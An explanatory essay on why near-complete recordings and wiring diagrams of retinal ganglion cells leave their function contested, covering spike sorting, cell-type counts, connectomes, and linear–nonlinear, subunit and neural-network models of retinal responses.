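# Why complete recordings of retinal circuits still left their function contested

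## The retina and four questions about what a cell computes

The retina is a sheet of nervous tissue at the back of the eye, about a fifth of a millimetre thick. It turns light into electrical signals, processes them in several stages and sends the result along the optic nerve to the rest of the brain. Neuroscientists like to study it because it is a piece of the central nervous system with a clear input and output. They can take it out of the eye, keep it working in a dish, project an image onto its light receptors and record the output. Since the early 2000s they have recorded nearly all the output cells in small patches of retina at once, and they have mapped much of the wiring that leads to those cells.

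Specialists still disagree about how far these data explain the retina. They disagree partly over facts and partly because "compute" covers several questions that need different evidence.

### The cells and their connections

The retina contains five classes of neuron, whose cell bodies lie in three layers. Two zones of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another, separate these layers. The light receptors are at one end, with rods for dim light and cones for daylight and colour. The ganglion cells, at the other end, are the output neurons and the only class that sends fibres from the eye to the brain (Seung and Sümbül, 2014, *Neuronal Cell Types and Connectivity*). The other three classes, the bipolar, horizontal and amacrine cells, are interneurons.

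Bipolar cells are the only route from the photoreceptors to the ganglion cells, and the signal already divides among them, as Masland (2012) explains in *The Neuronal Organization of the Retina*. Photoreceptors release less of their transmitter, glutamate, in the light than in the dark. Glutamate excites some bipolar cells, called OFF cells, so they become active when the light dims. Other bipolar cells, called ON cells, have a receptor molecule through which glutamate inhibits them, so they become active when the light brightens. Bipolar cells also differ in speed and other properties, and mammals have about twelve types in all. Almost every cone sends signals to almost all of these types.

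Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways. A horizontal cell averages the light over a wide area and subtracts a proportionate amount from the output of the receptors there, which keeps a bright object from overwhelming the circuit. Amacrine cells receive excitation from bipolar cells and inhibit bipolar cells, ganglion cells and one another. Some neighbouring cells also pass current directly through electrical synapses. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) counts about 100 types of retinal neuron and cites recent estimates of up to 140.

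The retina has roughly 100 million receptors but only one million ganglion cells, according to *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025). Whatever the brain learns from the eye has to pass through the ganglion cells' fibres. Recording every ganglion cell is attractive because the recording would contain everything that the eye sends out.

### Spikes, receptive fields and test images

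Most retinal neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages. Ganglion cells and some amacrine cells fire spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that either happen or do not. One spike from a cell looks much like the next, so the cell's signal lies in how many spikes it fires and when.

The receptive field of a ganglion cell is the region of the image, and the pattern within it, that changes the cell's firing. Masland credits the classic description to Hartline in 1938 and Kuffler in 1953. Light on the centre of an ON cell's receptive field excites the cell, and light on the surrounding ring suppresses it. In an OFF cell, these effects are reversed. Both types respond weakly to even illumination and strongly to a spot or an edge.

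In its simplest mathematical form, this is a filter. Let x be the list of brightness values in the image and K a list of weights, one for each position, positive in the centre and negative in the surround. The predicted firing rate is r = φ(K · x). The filter multiplies each brightness by its weight and adds the products. The function φ then turns negative sums into zero, because a cell cannot fire a negative number of spikes. A fuller version also weights brightness values from the recent past.

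An artificial neural network repeats this arithmetic many times. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network does its task well. Anyone who has the trained network can then read every weight, and every activation for any input. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions, relies on that access.

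Experimenters have to estimate the filter K because they can't read it directly from a retina. A common method uses white noise, a flickering pattern in which the brightness of each patch changes at random, independently of its neighbours and of its own earlier brightness. The experimenter averages the stretches of flicker that came before each spike. Accidental patterns cancel out, and the average approximates the filter. Unlike a test with moving bars, which requires someone to suspect first that direction matters, this method needs no prior guess about what the cell detects.

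In natural scenes, unlike in white noise, neighbouring points tend to resemble each other, and movements of the eyes, head and body keep shifting the whole image. According to Virgili and Marre, these differences cause two problems. The retina adapts to the statistics of its input, so the estimated filter changes with the test pattern, and models built around a single filter can do well on artificial stimuli but fail to generalise to natural scenes. Testing every stimulus is also impossible because, as Meister notes, the space of possible stimuli has infinitely many dimensions. Any experiment samples that space sparsely, so even a recording of every cell captures responses to only a small part of the possible images.

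### What counts as a cell type

Retinal researchers usually ask about types of ganglion cell rather than individual cells. Seung and Sümbül define a cell type as a population of cells with similar molecules, anatomy and responses, classified at the finest level. They trust a type most when all three criteria give the same grouping.

The spacing of cells in the retina offers a further check on their types. Cells of one type are usually evenly spaced and together cover the whole image. Seung and Sümbül describe how this settled a dispute over mouse bipolar cells known as type 3. The cells' axons overlapped far too much for a single type. When antibody stains divided the group in two, each half covered the retina with little overlap, and researchers accepted two types in place of one.

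Ganglion cells took longer to count. In 2012 Masland estimated that the retina sends roughly 20 distinct encodings to the brain, at least half of them still undiscovered. In *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells* (2022), Goetz, Jessen and colleagues sorted 1,859 mouse cells into 42 types, which make up 89% of the ganglion cell population. Gene expression gives a similar figure, 45 types in the *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina*, and researchers now usually say "about 40". The primate count is lower and less certain. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022) leaves open whether primates have fewer types or whether researchers have yet to find the rest.

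The choice of stimulus affected which cell types could be told apart. Goetz and colleagues flashed spots of twelve sizes, centred on each cell's receptive field. Several types responded alike to a spot 200 micrometres wide and could be distinguished only when the size varied. One type responds to the onset of small spots and to the disappearance of large ones, so a single spot size would have misclassified it in the retina's most basic division, between cells that respond to light onset and those that respond to offset. Even with all twelve sizes, an algorithm that used only these responses chose the right type 59% of the time, against about 3% by chance.

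Seung and Sümbül observe that if ganglion cells were only centre–surround filters, it would be hard to understand why there are so many types. They find it more plausible that each type is the output of a distinct visual computation, but this leaves open the question of what such a computation is.

### Four questions about one cell

Someone who asks what a ganglion cell computes may want to know any of the following:

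- What does the cell respond to? The answer is an input–output function, a rule that predicts the response from the stimulus.
- How does the response arise? The answer is a mechanism: the parts and interactions that produce it.
- What do later neurons take from the cell's activity? This is its readout.
- What is the activity for? This is its purpose, whether evolution set it or the animal's present use of the signal does.

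The transient OFF-alpha cell, a large ganglion cell in the mouse retina, fires a short burst when a dark spot appears in its receptive field. "Darkness detector" is a fair description of the cell, at least for its response to isolated spots.

A retinal cell's response to a single dark spot does not always predict its response to other images. Krishnamoorthy, Weick and Gollisch (2017), in *Sensitivity to image recurrence across eye-movement-like image transitions through local serial inhibition*, showed mouse retinas a striped pattern that jumped about every 0.9 seconds, roughly as an image does when the eyes move. After each jump the stripes came to rest in one of four positions, which made sixteen combinations of old and new position. Between 5 and 10% of the recorded cells, which the team identified as transient OFF-alpha cells, fired a distinct burst after the jump only if the stripes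 had returned to their previous position. It hardly mattered which of the four positions this was, and changes in contrast did not abolish the effect.

Even a complete input–output function would leave the mechanism open, because different circuits can produce the same response. Masland notes, for example, that mice and rats lack one of the two types of horizontal cell that most mammals have, yet their ganglion cells have ordinary centres and surrounds. Spike recordings were not enough to explain the recurrence burst, so Krishnamoorthy and colleagues also applied drugs, recorded from inside cells and built a model. From these they inferred a chain in which one inhibitory neuron suppresses another.

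Researchers are still adding to the mechanism of this cell. In *Retinal Electrical Synapses Prime Neighbor Cells to Amplify Looming Related Threat Signals*, Völgyi, Szarka and colleagues (2026) recorded from one cell while showing an expanding dark spot over the receptive field of a neighbouring OFF-alpha cell. The recorded cell fired as well, but it did not fire when a stationary spot or a moving bar appeared in the same place. A drug that blocks electrical synapses nearly abolished the effect. The team also removed these synapses genetically in living mice, which then fled from an expanding spot in fewer than one trial in five, compared with more than four in five for control mice. This behavioural result is harder to interpret because the genetic change affected a group of cells that includes eight ganglion cell types.

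Readout depends on neurons outside the eye. A later neuron might respond to the number of spikes in the burst, to the time of the first spike, or only to bursts that arrive from several cells together. The ganglion cell's spikes are compatible with all three. Meister adds that signals from different ganglion cell types already combine in the thalamus and the superior colliculus, two brain regions that receive them. Völgyi and colleagues gave anaesthetised mice eye drops containing a blocker of electrical synapses, and compared recordings made from the colliculus with and without the drug while the mice were awake. Under the drug, some neurons stopped responding to the expanding spot and others started. About half responded in both conditions, with altered timing. The change in the retina evidently affects the colliculus, but the experiment does not show which aspect of the retinal signal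 collicular neurons use.

The boldest claims are about a cell's purpose. An expanding dark spot overhead resembles a diving bird, and a mouse that sees one usually runs for shelter, or freezes if there is none. In 2021, Wang Fei and colleagues disabled the transient OFF-alpha cells, which abolished the response, according to the Institute of Neuroscience's *Researchers Reveal Labeled Line in the Mouse Retina*. Activating the cells with no spot in view triggered escape or freezing. The announcement calls the cells a "labeled line", a channel dedicated to one kind of message.

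Lee, Weinberg-Wolf and colleagues (2024) obtained a narrower result in *Specific retinal neurons regulate context-dependent defensive responses to visual threat*. They destroyed all four types of alpha cell, including the transient OFF type. Only 9 of 15 treated mice then entered the shelter, compared with 11 of 12 controls, but freezing without a shelter did not change significantly. Freezing depended on a different group, the ganglion cells that are themselves sensitive to light. These results complicate the labelled-line account but do not refute it, because the samples are small and the treatment hit several cell types at once.

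A cleaner experiment would not settle the cell's function, because a cell can be necessary for escape and also serve other purposes. It is not obvious how signalling that the same image has returned would help a mouse evade a hawk, and Virgili and Marre cite this cell type as one that different tasks share. Meister points out that the ganglion cells that respond to expanding dark objects also respond to flashed ones, which do not make a mouse flee. On this view, the selectivity of the behaviour probably comes from later neurons that combine several channels.

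The four questions constrain one another. A complete account of the mechanism would let researchers calculate the response to any image, and a guess about purpose suggests which images to try. Researchers had abundant recordings of responses, but these support much weaker inferences about mechanism, readout or purpose.

This helps to explain why two reviews from 2025 can sound so different. Meister writes that the study of the retina has reached "a remarkable state of completion", while Virgili and Marre call understanding of how it processes natural stimuli "still limited". Meister aims to predict the firing of ganglion cells from the light that falls on the receptors, and his review lists as unsolved the question of why the retina has the cell types it does. Virgili and Marre want models that work for natural scenes and that connect each cell type to the tasks it serves. Beyond these different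 aims, the reviews also disagree about how well simple circuit models predict responses to natural scenes. Even with nearly complete recordings of the output cells, specialists could still disagree about mechanism and purpose, and in part about the input–output function itself.

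## What the complete recordings captured and what they left out

Retinal physiologists call a recording complete when it contains the spikes of nearly every ganglion cell in one small patch. They wanted every cell, not just a large sample, because salamander ganglion cells up to 200 micrometres apart carry overlapping information about the image, and a circle of that radius holds about 200 of them. In *Mapping a Complete Neural Population in the Retina*, Marre, Amodei and colleagues (2012) set out to record every cell in such a group. Dario Amodei, one of the two lead authors, now runs the AI company Anthropic and has argued for a comparable effort to understand the inner workings of artificial neural networks.

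### From voltages to spikes

A multielectrode array is a flat plate with a grid of tiny electrodes. When a neuron fires, the voltage in the fluid around it dips briefly, and nearby electrodes record the dip. Marre and colleagues built an array of 252 electrodes, spaced 30 micrometres apart over a square 450 micrometres wide. They removed the retina from a salamander's eye in the dark, pressed the ganglion cell side against the array and kept the tissue alive in an oxygenated salt solution while showing it images.

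The dip fades over about 30 micrometres, so one spike appears on several electrodes and each electrode picks up several cells. Spike sorting is the task of working out which cell fired each spike. The team did it in five steps:

1. Software subtracted slow voltage changes and flagged every moment when the voltage on any electrode dipped by more than six standard deviations of the noise. Each flagged moment gave a list of 252 voltages, one per electrode.
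2. The software gathered similar lists into clusters. A cell stays in one place, so its spikes leave much the same pattern on the array each time.
3. For each cluster, the software took the median voltage on every electrode over 6.5 milliseconds. The result is a template, the typical trace of one presumed cell.
4. The software then returned to the raw recording. It found the template that best matched a flagged stretch, subtracted it, and looked for the next match in what remained. In this way it could separate spikes that overlapped in time.
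5. The researchers inspected the results by hand. They split templates that mixed two cells and merged duplicates, which arise when a cell fires a burst and its later spikes are smaller than its first.

The fourth step assumes that the voltages from different cells add together: s(t) = Σ aᵢⱼ wⱼ(t − tᵢ) + e(t). Here s(t) is the recorded voltage, wⱼ is the template of cell j, tᵢ is the time of a candidate spike, aᵢⱼ is its size relative to the template, and e(t) is noise. Most of the aᵢⱼ are zero, because few cells fire at any moment, and the others should be close to one. After allowing for noise, this sum accounted for 97% of the variation in voltage wherever there were spikes.

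A neuron cannot fire twice within about two milliseconds, so shorter gaps in a sorted spike train suggest that it mixes spikes from two cells. Half of the trains had no such gap, and very few had more than a handful. The team also added artificial spikes to the recording at known times and ran the software again. Error rates stayed below 2.5% for spikes in the size range produced by 93% of the cells, and below 0.2% for the largest spikes. The method was weakest for neighbouring cells with nearly identical templates, because it missed some spikes that the two cells fired within a millisecond of each other. On average this affected only 0.2% of spikes in such pairs, but studies of whether cells fire together depend on counting these near-simultaneous spikes.

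### Checking for missing cells

Spike sorting cannot reveal a cell that stayed silent or lay too far from an electrode. To count the cells independently, Marre and colleagues placed a crystal of fluorescent dye on the stump of the optic nerve before the recording. The dye travelled back along the fibres, so it labelled only ganglion cells. The array was transparent, so the team could photograph the labelled cells above it afterwards.

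One retina had 242 labelled cells and 228 templates, or 94%. Another recording reached about 80%, so the "up to 95%" in the paper's abstract describes the best case. The cell and template counts also agreed region by region, down to areas with only nine electrodes, so it is unlikely that false templates were making up for missed cells.

As a second check, the team mapped the cells' receptive fields with a flickering checkerboard and found an average area of 0.0462 square millimetres. With 1,370 cells per square millimetre, about 63 receptive fields should cover each point of the image (0.0462 × 1,370 ≈ 63). In a region of about 150 by 200 micrometres, the recorded cells provided at least 90% of that number.

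If cells of one type cover the retina evenly, a gap in their pattern would also reveal a missed cell. This test worked for only one of the seven groups into which the team sorted the salamander cells. In the other groups the cells' receptive fields overlapped, and in two of them about 20 fields covered each point. Either each of these groups contains several types, or the receptive fields of a single salamander type overlap more than the textbook picture suggests. Marre and colleagues had grouped the cells only by the time course of their responses and allowed that finer divisions might exist. They recorded nearly all the cells in the patch but did not establish how many types there were.

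### Salamander, monkey and mouse

In 2004, researchers in the same Princeton laboratory had already recorded an estimated 80 to 100% of the salamander ganglion cells above an array of 30 electrodes. Marre and colleagues point out that this array was too small to record all the cells that respond to any one point in the image.

Alan Litke, E. J. Chichilnisky and colleagues instead recorded from the primate retina, using an array of 512 electrodes. According to Marre and colleagues, the large recordings of that period sampled only one or two cell types completely. One much-analysed data set, later used in the debate over whether cells that fire together carry extra information, contains 27 cells of two types, ON and OFF parasol. *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* counts 19 types that make up about 97% of the ganglion cells in the part of the primate retina it examined.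 Five of these, including the two parasol types, account for most of the cells. A "complete" primate recording therefore meant every cell of a chosen type, while in the salamander it meant nearly every cell in the patch.

Mouse ganglion cells are too densely packed for the array used on salamander retinas. *The functional diversity of retinal ganglion cells in the mouse* (Baden, Berens and colleagues, 2016) used calcium imaging instead. The team loaded the cells with a dye whose brightness changes with a cell's calcium level, which rises when the cell is active, and filmed the tissue through a microscope. The dye entered more than 92% of the cells in the ganglion cell layer. The team sampled 11,210 cells across 50 retinas.

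This method misses some of what an array captures. The microscope took 7.8 images a second, too few to resolve individual spikes. It also viewed only about 80 cells at a time, in a field 110 micrometres wide. To cover a patch of several hundred cells, the team recorded up to nine neighbouring fields one after another, so most cells in a patch were never recorded at the same moment. The layer also contains amacrine cells, so many of the filmed cells were not ganglion cells.

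Each mouse retina received the same four stimuli: a full-field flash followed by flicker of changing speed and contrast, a bar moving in eight directions, random noise, and alternating green and blue light. A clustering algorithm, followed by some sorting using anatomical markers, placed 71% of the cells in groups, 32 of which were groups of ganglion cells. On average, about two receptive fields from a group covered each point, which is plausible for a single mouse type whose cells overlap. One group had a coverage of 7.7, which fits a mixture of four types that prefer different directions of motion. Baden and colleagues inferred from such cases that the true number of types was above 32 and probably as high as 40. At least two known kinds of ganglion cell were largely missing from the analysis because they responded too weakly to the four stimuli.

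### The wiring diagrams

Recordings of the output cells do not show how the circuit behind them is connected. Anatomists find those connections by building a connectome, a map of neurons and their synapses. They use an electron microscope to image a block of tissue in layers tens of nanometres apart, then trace each neuron through the stack of images.

Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues traced 950 neurons through the zone where bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells meet (*Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina*, 2013). The traced area measured 114 by 80 micrometres, and the work took more than 20,000 hours of human annotation as well as machine learning. Palmer's news report from the day of publication, *Scientists Make Retina Wiring Diagram*, called the result "a complete neural wiring diagram" of a small piece of retina.

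The recording was complete only in a limited sense. Every ganglion cell had branches that extended outside the imaged block, so part of its input was missing. The stain was chosen to show cell membranes and did not reliably show synapses. The software therefore listed 579,724 places where two neurons touched, and the team estimated the likelihood of a synapse from the contact area. For a bipolar cell and a ganglion cell with a total contact area of 0.08 square micrometres, the chance of at least one synapse was about 50%.

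Even so, researchers could use the map to plan new experiments. Helmstaedter and colleagues predicted from its connections that one type of ganglion cell would respond to motion. They also wrote that researchers had plausibly explained the computation in only a few retinal circuits, such as the one that detects the direction of motion.

*Digital Museum of Retinal Ganglion Cells with Dense Anatomy and Physiology* (Bae, Mu and colleagues, 2018) combined the anatomy and responses of the same cells. Almost 30,000 members of the online community Eyewire helped reconstruct 396 ganglion cells from a single patch of mouse retina, 0.3 by 0.35 millimetres. Other researchers had filmed calcium signals in that patch before preparing it for the microscope, and had used it to study the wiring of starburst cells, the amacrine cells behind direction selectivity. Bae and colleagues extracted usable signals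 for 326 ganglion cells, all in response to one stimulus, a bright bar moving in eight directions. They divided the cells into 47 clusters by shape and could confirm 24 as pure types.

Researchers had to combine data from different animals to relate these anatomical types to a wider range of responses. Goetz and colleagues aligned their recordings with 381 of the reconstructed cells and with gene-expression profiles from 35,699 others. Such an alignment shows what a typical cell of a given shape does, but not how one particular cell's connections produced that cell's responses.

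Eyewire presents its current project, Eyewire II, as an effort to map an entire mouse retina, but the data set covers a square of tissue one millimetre wide. Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Eyewire II* that the largest earlier volumes, of up to 0.1 square millimetres, covered about 0.6% of a mouse retina, so the new one covers about 6%.

By June 2026 people had checked and corrected more than 25,000 of its estimated 100,000 neurons. These included about 90% of the expected ganglion cells, but only 29% of the amacrine cells and 16% of the bipolar cells. Synapses are visible in this tissue, and software has located about 6.5 million ribbons, the structures that mark the output synapses of bipolar cells. It has not finished locating conventional synapses, through which amacrine cells deliver most of their inhibition. The project has imaged only small parts of the zone where photoreceptors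 contact bipolar cells.

Electrical synapses, which couple many types of retinal cell, are not visible in the recordings. Ströh and colleagues suggest starting the search for them where cells known to be coupled lie side by side, but these would only be candidate sites.

The recordings again cover fewer cells than the anatomy. The team recorded responses from 377 cells before fixing the tissue, only 224 of them ganglion cells. They propose to fill the gap by matching cell types with a separate collection of about 80,000 recorded cells, published by Gonschorek, Oesterle and colleagues (2026) in *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses*.

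### What "complete" meant

In the salamander experiments, a complete recording captured the spikes of roughly 80 to 95% of the ganglion cells above an array less than half a millimetre wide. The experimenters kept the retina in a dish and recorded for hours while showing it a handful of stimuli. Marre and colleagues wrote that such data contain virtually no "hidden variables", meaning unrecorded cells that carry a significant part of the sensory information, though they added that cells beyond the edge of the array can also respond to an image through their surrounds. Their description is fair for the output of the patch, but the recordings left almost all of the circuit that produces it unobserved.

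Along with spikes, the electrodes picked up slow voltage changes that the team attributed mostly to interneurons called bipolar cells. These signals were averages over many cells, however, and the first step of spike sorting removed them. Some amacrine cells, which are also interneurons, fire spikes, but these are so small that the software would rarely have accepted them. A complete recording therefore provides almost no direct information about what any single interneuron was doing.

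A wiring diagram shows that two cells are connected, and sometimes how many synapses they share, but not how strongly one drives the other. Ströh and colleagues found, for example, that two closely related types of bipolar cell have many more ribbons than a third. They suggest that the types may transmit with different gain, meaning that the same input would produce a larger or smaller output depending on the type. Testing this would require recording from the synapses.

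The strength of a connection also depends on the state of the tissue, and Eyewire II includes an unplanned example of this. Ströh and colleagues recorded five neighbouring fields in turn. Starburst cells responded to a step of light in the first field, became increasingly suppressed in the next three, and recovered in the last, which followed a longer pause. The team suspects that light from the earlier recordings had changed the adaptation of the later fields. If so, cells of one type, presumably with much the same wiring, responded differently to the same stimulus within a single experiment. Neither spike times nor electron micrographs directly show the chemical conditions behind such a change, including the levels of signalling molecules that adjust how neurons respond.

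An isolated retina is also cut off from everything that would use its signals. Baden and colleagues cite evidence that mouse ganglion cells project to at least 40 targets in the brain. None of these was in the dish, and there was no behaviour to compare with the spikes. The recordings were complete for the signals leaving the eye, but they could not show how the brain reads those signals.

### How few images an experiment can show

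Even the input–output function, for which these recordings provide the most direct evidence, remained unresolved for most possible images. A crude image of 10 by 10 black or white squares, each 69 micrometres wide like those Marre and colleagues used, would cover their array with some margin. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such images, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The team showed 30 random checkerboards a second for about an hour, or about 108,000 in total, which is roughly one in 10²⁵ of the possible images. Showing every image once at that rate would take more than 10²¹ years, about a hundred billion times the age of the universe. Including shades of grey and colour would raise the number further, as would varying the order of the images, which matters because ganglion cells respond to changes over time.

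If a cell follows a simple rule, its responses can be predicted without showing it every image. A cell that adds up the squares with fixed weights has only 100 weights to estimate, and an hour of flicker is usually enough. If the effect of one square can depend on another, there are also 4,950 pairs to estimate. Groups of three add 161,700 more combinations, which is more than the 108,000 images shown. A rule that allows every possible combination has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, as many as there are possible images. Any prediction about an unseen image therefore depends on an assumption about which combinations can be ignored. Recording 200 cells at once does not reduce the need for this assumption, because all 200 cells respond to the same images.

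The simple rule clearly failed for about 8% of the salamander cells. When Marre and colleagues averaged the checkerboards that came before these cells' spikes, they found only noise where the receptive field should have been. Yet the cells responded consistently to a repeated film clip of a fish tank, to moving bars and gratings, and even to a repeated stretch of the checkerboard.

These cells may fire both when a square brightens and when it darkens, so that the two effects cancel in the average, but this can't be the full explanation because many of them clearly preferred either light onset or light offset when the whole screen flashed. Marre and colleagues suggested that the cancellation might happen at a finer scale. A dark square could excite the ganglion cell through one OFF bipolar cell, while a bright square in the same place could excite it through the surround of a neighbouring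 OFF bipolar cell. They did not test this idea, which involves interneurons that the array could not record. The recorded spikes were enough to show that these cells carry visual information, but Marre and colleagues left the question of what drives them to future studies.

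## Predicting responses: the standard model of the retina

The simplest rule for predicting a ganglion cell's spikes uses one filter followed by one threshold. It failed at the first step for about 8% of the salamander cells, because the flicker average contained no visible filter. For many other cells, the rule works well enough that physiologists start with it, and most later models are attempts to repair it. Specialists broadly agree on the main repair but disagree about how much of natural vision the repaired model covers.

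### One filter and where it fails

The rule r = φ(K · x) is called the linear–nonlinear (LN) model. After getting the filter K from the flicker average, the experimenter calculates K · x for every moment of the recording and plots the firing rate against it. The resulting curve is φ. A common extension, the generalised linear model, also uses the cell's recent spikes to predict its firing.

Virgili and Marre point out that the LN model is easy to interpret because K is itself an image, the one the cell responds to most strongly. The model also predicts that any change to the image that leaves K · x the same will leave the firing rate the same.

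Some cells in the cat's retina do not fit this prediction. In 1966 Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson distinguished two kinds of cat ganglion cell, X cells and Y cells. X cells behave as though they add up the light in their receptive fields. Y cells, as Meister describes them, fire every time an experimenter redistributes the light within the receptive field, even if the total stays the same.

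A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a ganglion cell gets its input from two subunits, each covering one of two neighbouring stripes, one light and one dark. When the stripes swap places, the subunit whose patch brightens carries a signal of +1, and the one whose patch darkens carries −1. Both signals then fall back to 0 until the next swap.

- If the cell adds the signals as they are, it gets (+1) + (−1) = 0 and stays silent, like an X cell.
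- If each subunit first turns negative signals into zero, which is called rectification, the cell gets max(0, +1) + max(0, −1) = 1 + 0 = 1, and it fires.

When the stripes swap back, the signals are −1 and +1, and the two sums are again 0 and 1. The second cell therefore fires at every reversal of the pattern, as a Y cell does. The first cell can't do this for any choice of φ, because its sum is 0 both at a reversal and at rest, so the rectification has to come before the addition. The rectification can also be partial. If a subunit passes on half of a negative signal, the sum at each reversal is 1 − ½ = ½, so X cells and Y cells can be two ends of one scale.

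White noise can hide this difference. Suppose that an experimenter shows the Y-like cell random squares, either white (+1) or black (−1), with one square covering each subunit, and that only the present brightness matters. Four patterns are possible, and the LN rule r = 1 + ½(x₁ + x₂) predicts the response to each of them exactly. It goes wrong when the experimenter shows something else:

| Brightness of the two squares | Response of the Y-like cell | Prediction of the LN rule |
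|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +½, −½ (fainter contrast) | ½ | 1 |
| 0, 0 (uniform grey) | 0 | 1 |

The mistake would not show up in the flicker data. Squares that are too large cause a different problem, because both subunits then receive the same signal and a Y cell responds just as an X cell would. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017), McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues note that earlier white-noise experiments often used coarse patterns or a uniform screen, which may have made the retina look simpler than it is.

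In 2016 Alexander Heitman, E. J. Chichilnisky and colleagues tested near-linear models of this kind on the primate retina with natural scenes. McIntosh's group and Virgili and Marre both cite the study as showing that models that can describe responses to artificial stimuli did not carry over to natural ones. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, found a similar problem in marmoset monkeys. They fitted LN models to white noise and to naturalistic movies, and filters fitted to one kind of stimulus predicted responses to the other less accurately than filters fitted to that other kind directly. They infer that the retina adapts its spatial processing to what it is shown. That may be right, but the best-fitting linear rule can also change with the stimulus when the circuit is nonlinear and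 fixed. The best linear rule for the toy cell above changes when the contrast drops, although nothing in the cell has adapted.

### The subunit model in full

What Meister calls the standard model extends the toy cell to the whole retina. The subunits are bipolar cells, and the rectification happens at the synapses through which they drive ganglion cells. The first equation gives the signal in a bipolar cell:

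Bᵢ(c, t) = ∫∫ Kᵢ(p − c, t′ − t) S(p, t′) dp dt′

S(p, t′) is the light at position p on the retina at time t′. Kᵢ, the filter of bipolar type i, depends only on the distance and direction of p from the cell's position c and on how long before the present time t the light arrived. The integral adds up the light, weighted by Kᵢ, over all positions and past times to give Bᵢ(c, t), the signal of the type i cell at c.

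The second equation combines these signals in a ganglion cell:

Gⱼ(c, t) = Σᵢ Σₚ wⱼᵢ(p − c) Nⱼᵢ(Bᵢ(p, t))

Gⱼ(c, t) is the response of a ganglion cell of type j at position c. Nⱼᵢ is the output function of the synapse, which usually rectifies, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the input from a type i bipolar cell at position p. The two sums run over bipolar types and positions. A final threshold can turn Gⱼ into a firing rate. In the toy cell there was one bipolar type at two positions, both weights were 1, and N(b) was max(0, b). If every N were a straight line, the expression would reduce to a single filter, which is the LN model.

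Horizontal and amacrine cells are present only indirectly in these equations. They help to give Kᵢ its inhibitory surround and its timing. Where that is not enough, Meister adds the amacrine cells explicitly:

Aₖ(c, t) = Σᵢ Σₚ uₖᵢ(p − c) Lₖᵢ(Bᵢ(p, t))

Here Aₖ is the signal of an amacrine cell of type k, and u and L are the weights and output functions of the synapses it receives from bipolar cells. The ganglion cell's response gains the term Σₖ Σₚ vⱼₖ(p − c) Mⱼₖ(Aₖ(p, t)), where v and M are the corresponding weights and output functions for the synapses from amacrine to ganglion cells. The weights v are negative where the amacrine cells inhibit.

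### The case that the retina is largely explained

Meister claims that these few equations, with different parameters for each type of ganglion cell, account for many behaviours that at first puzzled physiologists.

Sensitivity to texture most resembles the toy example. Many ganglion cells respond strongly to patterns much finer than their receptive fields, because each bipolar cell covers only a small part of the field and rectification stops the light and dark parts from cancelling. Researchers could explain these responses in detail by locating the bipolar cells and measuring their output functions.

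Other cells fire when a textured object moves differently from its background, but stay silent when the whole scene moves, as it does whenever the eyes move. The model's amacrine term can cancel the response to whole-scene movement. If movement in the centre contributes +1 and movement in the background contributes −1 through amacrine cells, a shift of the whole scene gives 0 and movement of the object alone gives 1. Meister reports that a version of the model with suitable output functions and amacrine input matched the recordings closely.

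Many ganglion cells also respond more to a patterned surface that approaches than to one that recedes. In the model, this bias comes from the interaction between centre and surround subunits, and it depends on rectification in both.

Some ganglion cells appear to anticipate motion. They fire near the leading edge of a moving object, although light receptors and synapses are slow enough that the response should trail behind it. A model can reproduce this effect with only nonlinear input from bipolar and amacrine cells and simple assumptions about where that input lands on the ganglion cell.

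Timing can carry information too. Some cells fire a short burst after either a brightening or a dimming, but they fire sooner after a dimming, so the time of the first spike indicates which occurred. The model reproduces this difference if the cell adds input from ON and OFF bipolar cells and the ON cells are slightly slower. The ON cells probably are slower, because their glutamate receptors act through a longer chain of chemical steps.

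Meister also describes how three peer reviewers of a new report on visual processing independently called the finding exciting and added that the existing model could explain it. They outlined the explanation, including some quantitative details. In a seminar abstract, Meister goes further and writes that major revisions to the model "seem increasingly unlikely". The peer-review anecdote is evidence that many specialists reason with the same model and find it useful. It is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the reviewers already knew the result.

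This worked in the retina and not elsewhere in the brain partly because the retina has a clear input and output. Meister also credits some fortunate conditions. The retina is self-contained, so researchers can explain what it does by studying the retina alone. In a dish, they can reach its cells with electrodes and drugs, and they can control the entire input layer, down to single receptors, by projecting an image.

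His list of ideas that were not needed is more contentious. It includes oscillations, detailed simulations of single neurons, and the search for a few hidden variables behind the activity of many cells. He argues that the last makes little sense for the retina because its million output cells are arranged to report different things. He also rejects attempts to assign a separate job to each interneuron. Horizontal cells, for example, sharpen spatial contrast but are also essential for processing colour. One type of amacrine cell drives certain bipolar cells in dim light, but those bipolar cells drive it in bright light.

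Meister thinks the work is unfinished. He compares retinal researchers to physicists who know the particles (cell types) and the forces (synapses) but have no theory of why those particles exist. Efficient coding is the leading candidate for such a theory, but he thinks it would call for only two types of ganglion cell, while the mouse has about 40. He also leaves open which features the various types extract and how later brain areas combine them. A perfect input–output function would not answer these questions about purpose and readout.

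### How well the models predict natural scenes

McIntosh's group let a training procedure find whatever intermediate steps best predicted the spikes, without using the known circuit. They recorded salamander ganglion cells during fine white noise and during natural images that jittered to mimic eye movements. They trained a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, to predict the responses of all the recorded cells of a retina at once. The first layer had eight filters, each followed by rectification. The second combined their outputs into sixteen kinds of subunit, and the last weighted these to predict each cell's firing rate.

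On natural scenes, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses nearly reached the limit set by the cells' variability across repeats. LN models and generalised linear models fell well short of that limit. They also failed to predict most of the response to white noise when the squares were fine enough.

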